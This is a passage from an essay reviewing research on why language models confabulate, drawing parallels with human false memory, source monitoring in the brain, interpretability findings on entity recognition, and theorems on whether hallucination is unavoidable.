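| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models extended the true link almost perfectly. After only four examples of each pairing, they also extended most of the arbitrary links, but less reliably, and in a few cases there is little sign that they did so. Qwen-2-7B did worse with programming languages than guessing among the five would have, and Mistral-7B did about as well as guessing with the wrong languages. Huang and colleagues tried six training speeds for each model and link and reported the one with the best test result, so the figures show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is.

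The effect also appeared with the names of real people. The researchers paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and taught the models both facts about half the people. For the other half, the correct sport's average rank was between 0.68 and 3.30, compared with 4.5 if the ten sports were ranked at random. Llama-3-8B's result varied widely between runs.

### Why training extends the link

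Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a much simpler model with a single attention layer. The model scores each possible answer for each person. Suppose the training text says that Anna and Ben both live in Paris and that Anna speaks French.

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | x |

The text doesn't mention Ben's language, so any value of x fits it equally well. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time, tends towards solutions that are small by a measure that depends on how the model stores the table.

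If the model stores every entry separately, gradient descent favours the table with the smallest sum of squares. Here the sum is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about Ben's language.

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, store such a table as the product of two others, one describing the people and one describing the answers. In that case, gradient descent favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows repeat one another. For this table it is

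√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|),

which is √5, or about 2.24, when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. The model therefore predicts that Ben speaks French. Put less formally, the model needs some description of Ben that leads to "Paris". The cheapest one is the description it already has for Anna, and that one also leads to "French".

This calculation doesn't depend on whether living in Paris is a reason to speak French. If the second column were "Assembly", x would still be 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, the predicted answer for a new person leads the alternatives by at least √(a/b) times the margin that training enforces for known people, or by at least the full margin if a is larger than b. The number of people in a group whose second fact the model learned is a, and the number whose second fact it did not learn is b. In the experiment, a is 4 and b is 16,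 so the lead is at least half the full margin. The predicted answer has some lead even if the model learned the second fact for only one person in the group.

The proof covers only the simple model with its attention held fixed, so it gives a plausible but unproven explanation of what larger models do. It is still the clearest support for the third premise because it identifies a single process that produces both the good inference and the bad one.

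The strong reading requires that no training text could separate the good links from the bad ones, and the proof doesn't imply that. When Huang and colleagues trained the version that stores every entry separately, it extended no links, so it made no false predictions of this kind but no useful ones either. However, engineers have other ways to prevent the false predictions. If the training text also mentioned people from Brazil who code in Python, the model would have evidence that a person's country doesn't determine their programming language, and it could still learn that Parisians speak French. Ordinary text contains many such exceptions.

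### A sound inference from odd evidence

Warner and colleagues used almost the same design in a task about who liked which places, and scored extending the link to a second person as good generalisation. Huang and colleagues call the same step a hallucination when the link is arbitrary.

The models generalised correctly from the evidence in their training text. Whenever that text gave the programming language of someone born in Brazil, it was the same one. A careful reader who knew nothing about programmers would make the same guess, and because the people are invented, the guess doesn't contradict any fact about them. We consider the link silly only because we know more about the world than the text contained.

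This defence works less well for the wrong languages, because the models had presumably learned long before that people in Paris speak French. That knowledge seems to have interfered somewhat, since the wrong languages were the hardest link to extend for three of the five models.

The weak reading still holds despite the objection, because it never required the model to reason badly. As with the gorillas and the onions, the same step can lead to a true answer or a false one. The objection does limit how many real confabulations the experiment can explain. A model that invents a citation produces one of many titles and authors that its training text made about equally plausible, rather than following a rule that the text confirmed every time.

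In Carpenter and Schacter's experiment, people misremembered the man's own room after connecting him with the boy, and this part of the result matters most to the psychological theory. Huang and colleagues also did not test for this effect, since they tested only the model's new predictions. To find it in a language model, researchers would have to check whether predicting Ben's language made the model worse at recalling what it had learned about Ben himself.

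### Common facts that displace rare ones

A different mechanism can produce falsehoods even when the training text contains the right answer. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with its leader that the word "singer" had too little influence on the answer. They call this knowledge overshadowing. The driver who remembered a stop sign made a similar error, except that he had never noticed the yield sign, whereas the model's prompt included the word "singer".

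To study this under controlled conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements, all treated as true. The statements came in paired types that shared most of their words but ended differently, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". In each pair, one type was two to 100 times as common as the other. The researchers measured how often the model gave the common ending to the rare beginning, relative to how often it completed the common type correctly.

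This error rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of how much more common the first type was, so an increase from 5 to 50 times as common had the same effect as an increase from 10 to 100. The rate rose in the same way when the distinguishing word made up a smaller part of the statement, and when the model was larger.

The effect of size is surprising, because the memory models in the previous sections mostly made fewer errors when they had more capacity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress text more efficiently and therefore generalise more strongly from common cases to rare ones. If so, better generalisation may itself cause more errors of this type, which would give the strong reading some support. But the measure covers only cases where a common fact competes with a rare one. As Zhang and colleagues accept, larger models can also store more information, so they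 do not necessarily make more errors overall.

Their remedy suggests that many of these errors are avoidable. It hides a word in the question, such as "singer", and measures how much the model's predictions change. It then gives more weight to whatever the hidden word contributed and less to the dominant association. This improved accuracy by 13% to 28% on three sets of test questions without further training, so the models must already have held the information needed for the answers it corrected. Accuracy scores don't show whether the remedy also suppresses some good guesses, as the strong reading would predict.

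### Shortcuts between facts

Some false statements combine two facts but omit the link between them. If David knows John and John knows Kim, a model may state that David knows Kim. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this error in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* by training small models on routes through artificial networks, where each step had to follow an existing connection.

The models became almost perfect, then got worse as training continued. In a network of 1,000 points divided into 50 clusters, accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. In a typical mistake, the model jumped straight to a point three steps away, usually skipping a point with few connections in favour of one with many. Dai and colleagues call this path compression. They think it happens because points that often occur near each other in the training routes become associated, and the association can outweigh the lack of a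 direct connection.

They found the same thing in language. They had another AI model write short stories about chains of relationships among 500 invented people, then trained new models on the stories. These models followed the chains most faithfully early in training and skipped more people later.

Path compression counts as a recombination error here because the model joins two people who never appeared in a direct relationship. The association behind it could also be useful, since David and Kim are connected through John and a model that links them could answer questions about their wider circle. Dai and colleagues did not measure any such benefit. Their models also went through the same routes many times, which may have made the decline worse than in ordinary training.

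Further training partly corrected the problem. When Dai and colleagues rewarded the models for using only real connections, accuracy rose by up to about 30 percentage points. Training them on additional correct routes raised accuracy by at most about 20 points and sometimes lowered it.

The study also found errors in which information stored in a model's weights overrode its context. In these tests, the context listed the connections the model was allowed to use. Early in training, or when they had few examples to learn from, models often used connections that existed in the full network but were missing from the list. So although the context is close to a verbatim record, a model does not always rely on it.

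### After learning new facts

Several studies, including one by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues from 2024, have found that models make more false statements after fine-tuning on facts that are new to them. Huang and colleagues propose that extended links are the reason. On this view, a model that learns where some new people live and what they do also picks up accidental patterns in those facts and applies them to other people.

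A simpler explanation is that training rewards answers for which the model had no basis. When a training example pairs a question about someone the model doesn't know with a confident answer, the model may learn to answer all questions about unknown people confidently, without combining any facts.

The two explanations predict different errors, though both could be true of the same model. If the model is extending links, its false statements should follow patterns in the new facts, such as assigning Assembly to everyone from Brazil. A habit of answering without a basis should also produce false statements on unrelated subjects, without such a pattern.

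### What recombination leaves out

No one knows how much of the confabulation in chatbots comes from recombination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists overshadowing as one of many causes, alongside gaps in a model's knowledge and failures to extract facts it has learned. Such lists don't give the share of errors due to each cause. Kim and colleagues' categories don't provide it either, because a model that never answers a question correctly may still have mixed up two real people.

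Researchers could better estimate how often errors come from recombination by tracing false details to their sources. If a model credits a chemist with a prize that another chemist with the same surname won, it has probably blended the two people. Researchers would have to compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance, because even a made-up year of death will be correct for thousands of other people.

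The answer also depends on how broadly we define "recombination". Every sentence a language model writes combines words and patterns from its training text, so in the broadest sense all confabulation is recombination, and the third premise is true but uninformative. If the word means joining elements of different facts, as it does in the research on memory, it covers the blended biography, the link from Brazil to Assembly and the shortcut from David to Kim. Overshadowing is a borderline case, because the model gives one fact where it should have given another.

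Recombination does not account for plain guessing, as when a model gives a plausible year of death for a minor poet whose death date never appeared in its training text. The model has not mixed up two poets, and it has no stored date it could have used instead. Theorems about rare facts concern this kind of error. The general knowledge behind the guess is valuable because it would also help the model write a convincing life of a fictional poet. But the model could have used that knowledge to reply that the poet probably died in the late nineteenth century and that it did not know the year.

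## Monitoring: telling a memory from an invention

People, too, often imagine conversations, journeys and accidents without believing they happened. To have a false memory, a person must construct something and then fail to notice that they constructed it.

### How people judge where a memory came from

In 1993 the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay published the source monitoring framework, an influential account of how people tell memories from inventions. On this account, memories include no separate record of their source. Someone who pictures a candle on a restaurant table has to infer from what the memory is like whether they saw the candle, imagined it or heard about it from a friend. Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, explain that people often do this quickly and without deliberation. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for judging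 whether something happened or was only imagined.

One cue is sensory detail. Memories of real events usually contain more colour, sound and spatial layout than memories of imagined ones, so people tend to take a vivid memory for a real one. This misleads them when they have a vivid imagination. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which people heard some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

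People can also conclude that they made a scene up if they remember the effort of inventing it. But an image that comes easily leaves little effort to remember, and *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* cites several studies in which people more often confused such images with things they had seen. A fluent imagination might therefore make monitoring harder, which could help explain why people who list many uses for a brick have more false memories.

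Plausibility is a third cue. A reader who remembers a claim but not where they read it may decide that it came from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, as *Source memory for advertisements* points out. This inference fails when the newspaper prints something out of character. Plausibility also does little to catch recombination errors, because a mixture of two real picnics is usually as plausible as either one.

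When a mistake would be serious, people can check a memory more slowly. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party can reject that memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day. But this check also relies on memory, and Johnson and Mitchell hold that the same mechanisms produce both correct and incorrect judgments about a memory's source. The weak reading therefore applies to monitoring as well as to imagination.

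### Pictures that nobody showed

Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, showed 26 adults the names of 90 everyday things, such as a saw or a carrot, half of them with a picture. The participants only had to say whether each thing was a vegetable. Six minutes later they saw the names again and had to remember which ones had come with a picture.

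On average, participants remembered a picture for 25.4 of the 45 names that had one and for 9.5 of the 45 that did not. Nobody had told them to imagine anything, so the researchers suggest that participants pictured some of the things spontaneously and later mistook those images for real pictures. Some of the errors must have been guesses, because there were only two possible answers.

To control what people imagined, Garrison and colleagues had 45 participants study familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Half of the pairs were missing the second word, which participants had to supply themselves. Later they saw or heard the first word and said whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or not encountered the pair. They were worse at recognizing that they had imagined a word when they had heard the pairs through headphones than when they had read them on a screen. This fits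 the framework, since inner speech is more like a voice than like print.

When participants made a mistake about an imagined word, they often said they had perceived it. When they made a mistake about a perceived word, they were less likely to say they had imagined it. The measure may exaggerate this bias because it divides source errors by all errors, including those in which participants called an old word new. Participants recognised imagined words better than perceived ones (90% against 83%, after a correction for false alarms), so they called fewer imagined words new, which raises the share of source errors for those words.

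### A fold at the front of the brain

Brain scans link reality monitoring to the middle of the prefrontal cortex, near the front. This area contains a fold, the paracingulate sulcus, that some healthy people lack. In *A Specific Brain Structural Basis for Individual Differences in Reality Monitoring*, Buda, Fornito and colleagues (2011) selected 53 volunteers by whether they had the fold in each half of the brain, then tested them on word pairs much like Garrison's.

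The 13 people without the fold on either side did worse overall. They correctly judged whether they had perceived or imagined a word 71% of the time, compared with 77% or 78% in the other groups (guessing would give 50%). That difference was not statistically significant on its own, but it was when they had to remember whether they or the experimenter had read a pair aloud (82%, compared with 86% to 89%). Their confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right. The groups were small, and *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, found consistent activity in this region only with a lenient statistical threshold.

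Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that the brain can confuse imagination with perception because it uses the same system for both. Their example is someone who imagines turning a couch to work out whether it will fit through a door. The perceptual system has already learned how objects look as they turn, so imagining the couch reuses that system. A separate copy for imagination would remove the risk of confusion, but it would waste neural resources. The risk therefore comes from sharing a system to save resources rather than from imagination itself, and a machine with different resources need not make the same compromise.

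*Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) supports the idea of a shared system. About 270 people imagined a striped pattern while they looked at visual noise. On the last trial, the researchers secretly faded in a real pattern that was barely visible. When its stripes ran in the direction people imagined, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% when the stripes were at right angles to that direction. People apparently added what they imagined to what they saw and judged whether the total was strong enough to be real. Scientific American reports a later study in which activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in both seeing and imagining, predicted whether people judged something real. Both studies concern perception in the moment, though, and people may need other cues to judge a memory from last year.

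### Warnings and slower judgement

If false memories depend on monitoring, people should have fewer of them when they monitor more carefully. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, tested this with a silent film of a burglary. Participants watched the film, took a memory test and then heard a summary with some wrong details, such as a rope tied to a bucket instead of an umbrella. Before the summary, 21 participants heard a warning that nobody had been able to verify it, and 22 heard no warning.

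On the final test, the unwarned group chose the summary's wrong details 52% of the time and the warned group 29%. The unwarned group answered the same questions correctly 37% of the time and the warned group 59%, so correct answers accounted for nearly all of the reduction in errors. The warning did not significantly affect answers about details that the summary had described correctly or left vague.

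A warning before the summary can change both what people store and how they later judge it, while a warning just before the test can change only the judgement. A meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay, which Karanian and colleagues cite, found that these later warnings roughly halve the effect of misinformation.

Careful thinking may help with word lists too. In an experiment from *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation*, students who had first written about a time when careful reasoning worked falsely recalled 21% of the critical lures, compared with 31% for those who had written about intuition. The two groups recalled almost the same share of the real words (53% and 54%). The experiment had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether reasoning reduced false recall or intuition increased it.

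People can also monitor better if they have stored something distinctive to look for. This may be why picturing sentences made errors like the broken cinder block less common in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*. In the first experiment, the error rate was 36% with imagining and 46% to 49% without, but in a second experiment, a Bayesian analysis did not support the reduction. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* reports that cues to a memory's source also seem to reduce imagination inflation.

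Warnings do less against errors from mixing up similar events. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four videos of similar spying missions, followed by a false account of the first. Some of its wrong details were new, and others came from one of the other three missions. On a multiple-choice test, a general warning cut the average number of new details that people accepted from 0.49 to 0.31 out of two. For details from the other missions, the drop from 0.34 to 0.31 was not significant. The warning had no significant effect when people recalled the mission without options to choose from.

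This suggests that monitoring does not reliably remove recombination errors. People had really seen the details from the other missions, so they probably remembered those details with the same sensory richness as the correct ones.

### Confabulation as a failed check

In Moscovitch's account of clinical confabulation, the hippocampus returns whatever a cue brings up, relevant or not, while the frontal lobes direct the search and check the result. This check failed in the patient HW, who explained away his grown children instead of doubting his belief that he had been married for four months.

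Armin Schnider proposed that the failure happens earlier, in a filter that suppresses memories irrelevant to the present. In 1999, he and Radek Ptak tested this by showing patients a series of pictures and asking them to point out the repeats. They then showed the same pictures in further series and asked patients to count a picture as a repeat only if it had already appeared in the current series. Patients who confabulated spontaneously made more false alarms with each series, while other patients with amnesia did not. The confabulating patients had stored the pictures but could not tell which memories belonged to the current series.

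The two accounts differ on how much questioning could help correct a patient. If the patient's check on retrieved memories has failed, someone else's questions might partly replace it. If Schnider's filter has failed, questions may do little good, because an old memory already feels like part of the present by the time the patient considers it. The case of C, who thought it was 1976, fits Schnider's account better. Garrison and colleagues add that a patient who fails to recognise a passing thought as their own might produce a more fantastic story, with no single memory behind it.

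On either account, the frontal damage removes a process that would have stopped the patient from believing the false content, but it does not create that content. This shows that a worse check produces more errors, but the strong reading is about whether improving the check would sacrifice anything useful.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names in language models

A language model has some information it could use to tell a memory from an invention, because its probabilities are usually more spread out when it has not retained a fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that researchers can often interpret. Some components became active in response to the names of films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model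 had facts about, and others in response to names it had no facts about.

Strengthening the "unknown" component made the chat version of the model decline questions about people it knew, while strengthening the "known" component made it invent facts about people it did not know. The researchers had found both components in the version from before chat training, so later training had apparently connected an existing signal to refusal.

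In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the components leading the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and that a familiar name switches them off. The model said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially changed the model's internal signals, it said Batkin played chess.

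The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model had not learned his papers well. People make much the same mistake when they accept "sleep" because it feels familiar. The signal tracks whether the model has learned about the person, which doesn't show whether it has the particular fact the user needs.

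These models are several generations old, and current ones may use better signals. But the experiments show that a model can contain a check separate from the facts it governs, and that changing the check changes how often the model makes things up.

### Confidence and sources

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at other confidence levels. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model was well calibrated before chat training and less so afterwards. Early chat models also tended to overstate their confidence when asked to put it into words.

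A good monitor has to be more confident in true answers than in false ones, and calibration alone does not ensure this. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the errors. Consistent errors are a problem here, as Kim and colleagues found when uncertainty-based methods corrected few of them. The title of a paper by Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, indicates that people have a related difficulty.

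A model can also be uncertain without its answers showing it. The tests of Kim's models and the small DeepSeek model showed that how often a model answers "I don't know" depends on its instructions and settings as well as on what it can detect.

Reporting a source is harder. A model can point to a passage in its context, but ordinary training leaves no record in the weights of which document a fact came from. Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave a model a kind of source memory by assigning each training document an identifier and teaching the model to cite it. In this small demonstration on artificial data, the method worked with little harm to the model's general ability to predict text.

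*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether models can tell their own words from someone else's. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model seems to have judged the word's source from internal evidence, as people do, and was misled when Lindsey falsified that evidence.

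### What better monitoring would cost

If a confabulation needs both an invention and a failed check, developers can reduce confabulation by improving the check, without changing the process that generates ideas. This counts against the strong reading. After a warning, Karanian's participants had fewer false memories but no fewer true ones, and the students who had written about careful reasoning recalled as many real words as the others.

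A defender can reply that monitoring is also fallible, and that stricter monitoring will exclude truths along with falsehoods. Karanian's experiment could not have detected much of this, because participants had to answer every question. Smołka and Rubínová describe earlier studies of the "tainted truth effect", in which people who had been warned rejected true details because an unreliable source had mentioned them. In their own experiment, the warning did not significantly change the number of correct answers.

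The share of true answers a monitor rejects depends on how well it separates them from false ones. Suppose a system gives each answer a confidence score. The scores for true and false answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for true answers is higher by d. A cut-off that blocks 95% of the false answers is 1.645 above their average. It also blocks a share Φ(1.645 − d) of the true ones, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

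| Distance between the averages (d) | False answers blocked | True answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 74% |
| 2 | 95% | 36% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

Blocking false answers also blocks many true ones when the monitor is poor, but only a modest number when it is good. The system generates the same answers in every row of the table, so the size of the loss depends on the monitor. A defender of the strong reading could still say that some loss is unavoidable, because the curves always overlap and no cut-off in this example blocks every false answer while letting any true one through.

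New ideas are harder to monitor. A monitor that relies on familiarity may treat a true new idea much like a false one, because neither matches anything the system has learned. If it blocked both, the system would lose the useful novelty that the strong reading is about.

Instead of blocking a guess, a speaker can label it as one. Someone who has learned that chimpanzees like onions can say that gorillas probably do too, and add that this is a guess. The listener still gets the idea and can test it.

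## Necessity: whether a flexible language model must confabulate

A language model does not have to confabulate if it labels its guesses as guesses or withholds them. Some writers conclude that hallucination is inevitable, citing several theorems that seem to imply that language models will always produce falsehoods. But each theorem applies only to models that meet certain conditions. The theorems would show that a flexible model must confabulate only if a model could not avoid those conditions without becoming less flexible.

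### Facts that appear only once

The best-known theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a model would invent such facts even if its training text contained no errors. Their reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Some facts appear exactly once in the training text. By a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, their share of the text is a good estimate of how often the next fact from the same source would be new.
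2. A calibrated model, in the sense used here, gives statements about as much probability, on average, as they have in real text. It must therefore produce new statements about as often as real text does.
3. The model has no way to tell which new statements are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the new statements it produces are false.

With a probability of at least 99%, the share of the model's statements that are false is at least

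M − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and M is the number of facts that appear once divided by n.

Suppose a training set of a million documents contains 200,000 facts that appear only once, so M is 20%. If there are ten million possible falsehoods for every true fact, the third term is negligible. The last term is 0.7%. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time. If its miscalibration were 15%, that minimum would fall to 4.3%.

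The facts that appear once in the training text only help to estimate how many facts the text left out. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

The theorem does not cover systematic facts, such as the results of sums, because a model can learn the rules behind them. It also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that usually appear several times. Kalai and Vempala put most publications in this group, since authors and indexes list them repeatedly. The theorem therefore probably does not make it unavoidable that a model will invent citations, a notorious kind of confabulation. A model may still invent them because it has too little capacity to store every title.

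### Judging statements and generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also related it to the simpler task of classifying statements as true or false, where half of the test statements are truths drawn from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked at random.

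Any language model can serve as the classifier. If there are E possible falsehoods, it accepts a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. It can then make two kinds of mistake:

- It accepts a falsehood. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so a model that accepts 10% of all falsehoods must generate falsehoods more than 10% of the time.
- It rejects a truth. If the model gives many truths too little probability, the rest has to go somewhere, and unless the model is miscalibrated, most of it goes to falsehoods.

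Adding these together gives

err ≥ 2 × err_c − V/E − δ,

where err is how often the model generates falsehoods, err_c is how often it misclassifies the test statements, V is the number of valid statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. The 2 is there because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of the statements must therefore generate falsehoods about 20% of the time, if there are far more falsehoods than truths.

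This explains why models seldom misspell words. Spelling has patterns that they can learn, but birthdays do not. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The bound depends on calibration, but not on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of network. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not the later ones. As a counterexample, they describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers using only a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

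That system refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but not the strong reading, because the only new things it can produce are the results of sums. A better reason to doubt the strong reading is that "calibrated" has an unusual meaning here. A model that doesn't state birthdays it hasn't learned counts as miscalibrated if people in its training text usually state them. Yet the probabilities it assigns to those birthdays could still be well calibrated in the usual sense. Giving up this sort of calibration means no longer matching how often people make certain claims, which is different from losing the ability to generate them.

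### Anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, come closest to proving that a model cannot produce novelty without also producing falsehoods. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates too, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

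They make two assumptions. At most K statements are true, out of a much larger number of possible ones, and every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If U statements are missing, the chance that any one of them is true is at most K/U. When a model gives a total probability g to the missing statements, the expected share of its output that is false is at least

g × (1 − K/U).

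Suppose K is 1,000 and U is a billion. At most one new statement in a million is then true, so a model that goes beyond its training data 5% of the time will be wrong almost every time it does.

The second assumption, that all new statements are equally likely to be true, is the weak point because it rules out useful inference. Guessing that gorillas like onions is worthwhile only because what we know about chimpanzees makes this more likely than that gorillas like gravel. Under the theorem's assumptions, a model that stopped producing new statements would lose almost no true ones, so tolerating falsehoods brings no useful novelty.

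Das and Srivastava also consider a weaker assumption, in which some missing statements can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. By the same reasoning, the minimum share of false output then becomes g × (1 − rK/U), which falls as better evidence for a guess raises r. In the example, r would have to be 500,000 for a guess to have an even chance of being true, and only half of the new output would then have to be false.

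The framework also defines a true statement as one that belongs to the source of the training text. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if that statement is a real discovery.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models that choose each word using only the previous few words. After training on 2,350 customer reviews, the models that produced more new text also produced more text that people and four AI judges rated as unlike a review. These models could not check their output, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback might reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

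### Covering every truth

Another line of research measures what a model loses by avoiding falsehoods. It grew out of E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s on learning a language from examples. A "language" here is a set of strings, which can stand for the set of all true statements. A generator sees more and more examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a generator can always eventually stop making errors if the possible languages can be put in a list, even an infinite one. But their generator might then produce only a tiny part of the language.

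Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could avoid errors and still cover the whole language. Let K be the true language and S the examples seen so far. A generator is consistent if everything it can produce is in K but not in S, and it has breadth if it can produce everything in K that is not in S. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that either goal is trivial alone in a related setting, where a generator can avoid errors by repeating its training examples or achieve breadth by allowing every possible string.

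Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for many collections of languages, no generator that writes one token at a time can achieve both. These are the collections for which a learner cannot be sure of eventually settling on the right language, and they include most of the interesting ones.

An example shows why. On an endless street, either every house is occupied or exactly one is empty. The learner hears statements such as "House 7 is occupied", in any order. It eventually hears about every occupied house, but it never hears that a house is empty.

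Suppose a speaker mentions houses 2, 3, 4 and so on, but not house 1. If house 1 is the empty one, a consistent generator must eventually rule it out. Once it does, the speaker mentions house 1 and withholds another house that hasn't been mentioned yet. If this repeats forever, the speaker eventually mentions every house, so all of them are occupied. But the generator keeps ruling out occupied houses, so it never achieves lasting breadth.

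This result is the closest formal counterpart to the idea that flexibility leads to errors, because it describes a trade-off and not only a minimum error rate. A generator that can produce every true statement will sometimes produce a false one, and preventing this means losing some true statements.

The loss can be small, though. In the example, a generator could name only houses with higher numbers than any in its input so far. Once the input includes a house beyond the empty one, the generator will never be wrong again, and at any moment it leaves out only a finite number of houses on an infinite street. Breadth is also an extreme demand, since no user needs a model that can state every truth.

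The trade-off disappears if the learner also gets negative examples, such as "House 4 is empty". It can then assume that every house is occupied until an example shows otherwise, which leads to full breadth with no lasting errors. Kalavasis and colleagues prove the same for every collection of languages that can be listed. They see this as a reason to train models on human feedback, which includes examples of wrong outputs as well as right ones. Real feedback covers few statements and contains mistakes, so it would not achieve the theorem's result, but the theorem shows that the trade-off comes from missing information and not from generating new text as such.

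### How much breadth a generator has to give up

Kleinberg and Fan Wei have since worked out how much of a language an error-free generator can cover. If the strings are in a fixed order, such as from most to least important, the generator can produce half of them. No generator can guarantee more, because the examples may use up the other half.

That average can hide large gaps. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) give the example of removing a run of whole numbers starting at each power of two, with the runs slowly getting longer. Only about one number in 5,000 is missing up to a million, but the runs eventually exceed any given length. They prove that for some collections of languages, but not all, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions nearly empty. By analogy, a chatbot that avoided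 all falsehoods might be broad on average and still have almost nothing to say about a whole subject. Nobody has shown that human knowledge resembles the collections for which this happens.

Deadlines give the strong reading more support. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) ranks true statements by plausibility and credits each one only if the generator produces it in time. For some collections, if a generator eventually stops making errors, the share of truths it produces on time keeps falling back towards zero. A generator that continues to make occasional errors can again reach a share of one half, as long as the deadlines are not too tight.

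Here errors really do buy useful output, but the generator needs fewer and fewer of them. If the statement ranked number i is due by step i², for example, the error rate can fall almost as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. At step one million, 1/√t is 0.1%. (The theorem describes the long run, so this figure is only an illustration.)

Making more errors does not always allow more breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied collections too large to put in a list. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, they constructed a collection for which no generator can have a lower error rate, and no generator can have more breadth however many errors it makes.

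### Whether the architecture forces an answer

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute the problem to the transformer itself, which they argue must always add another token and has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain". Training rewards it for text that resembles human writing, and later training often rewards complete answers. In their example, a model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle may write a fluent account, even though it gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. They accept that newer models are less likely to make this particular mistake, but regard the improvement as a filter that leaves the underlying defect unchanged.

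A transformer has to continue the text, but it can continue with "I don't know" instead of a claim about Galileo, and models can learn to decline when a name is unfamiliar. The user then doesn't receive a falsehood, whether declining removes the defect or only hides it. Even if Ackermann and Emanuilov are right about transformers, falsehoods would be a consequence of one design, and they propose other designs that could withhold an answer.

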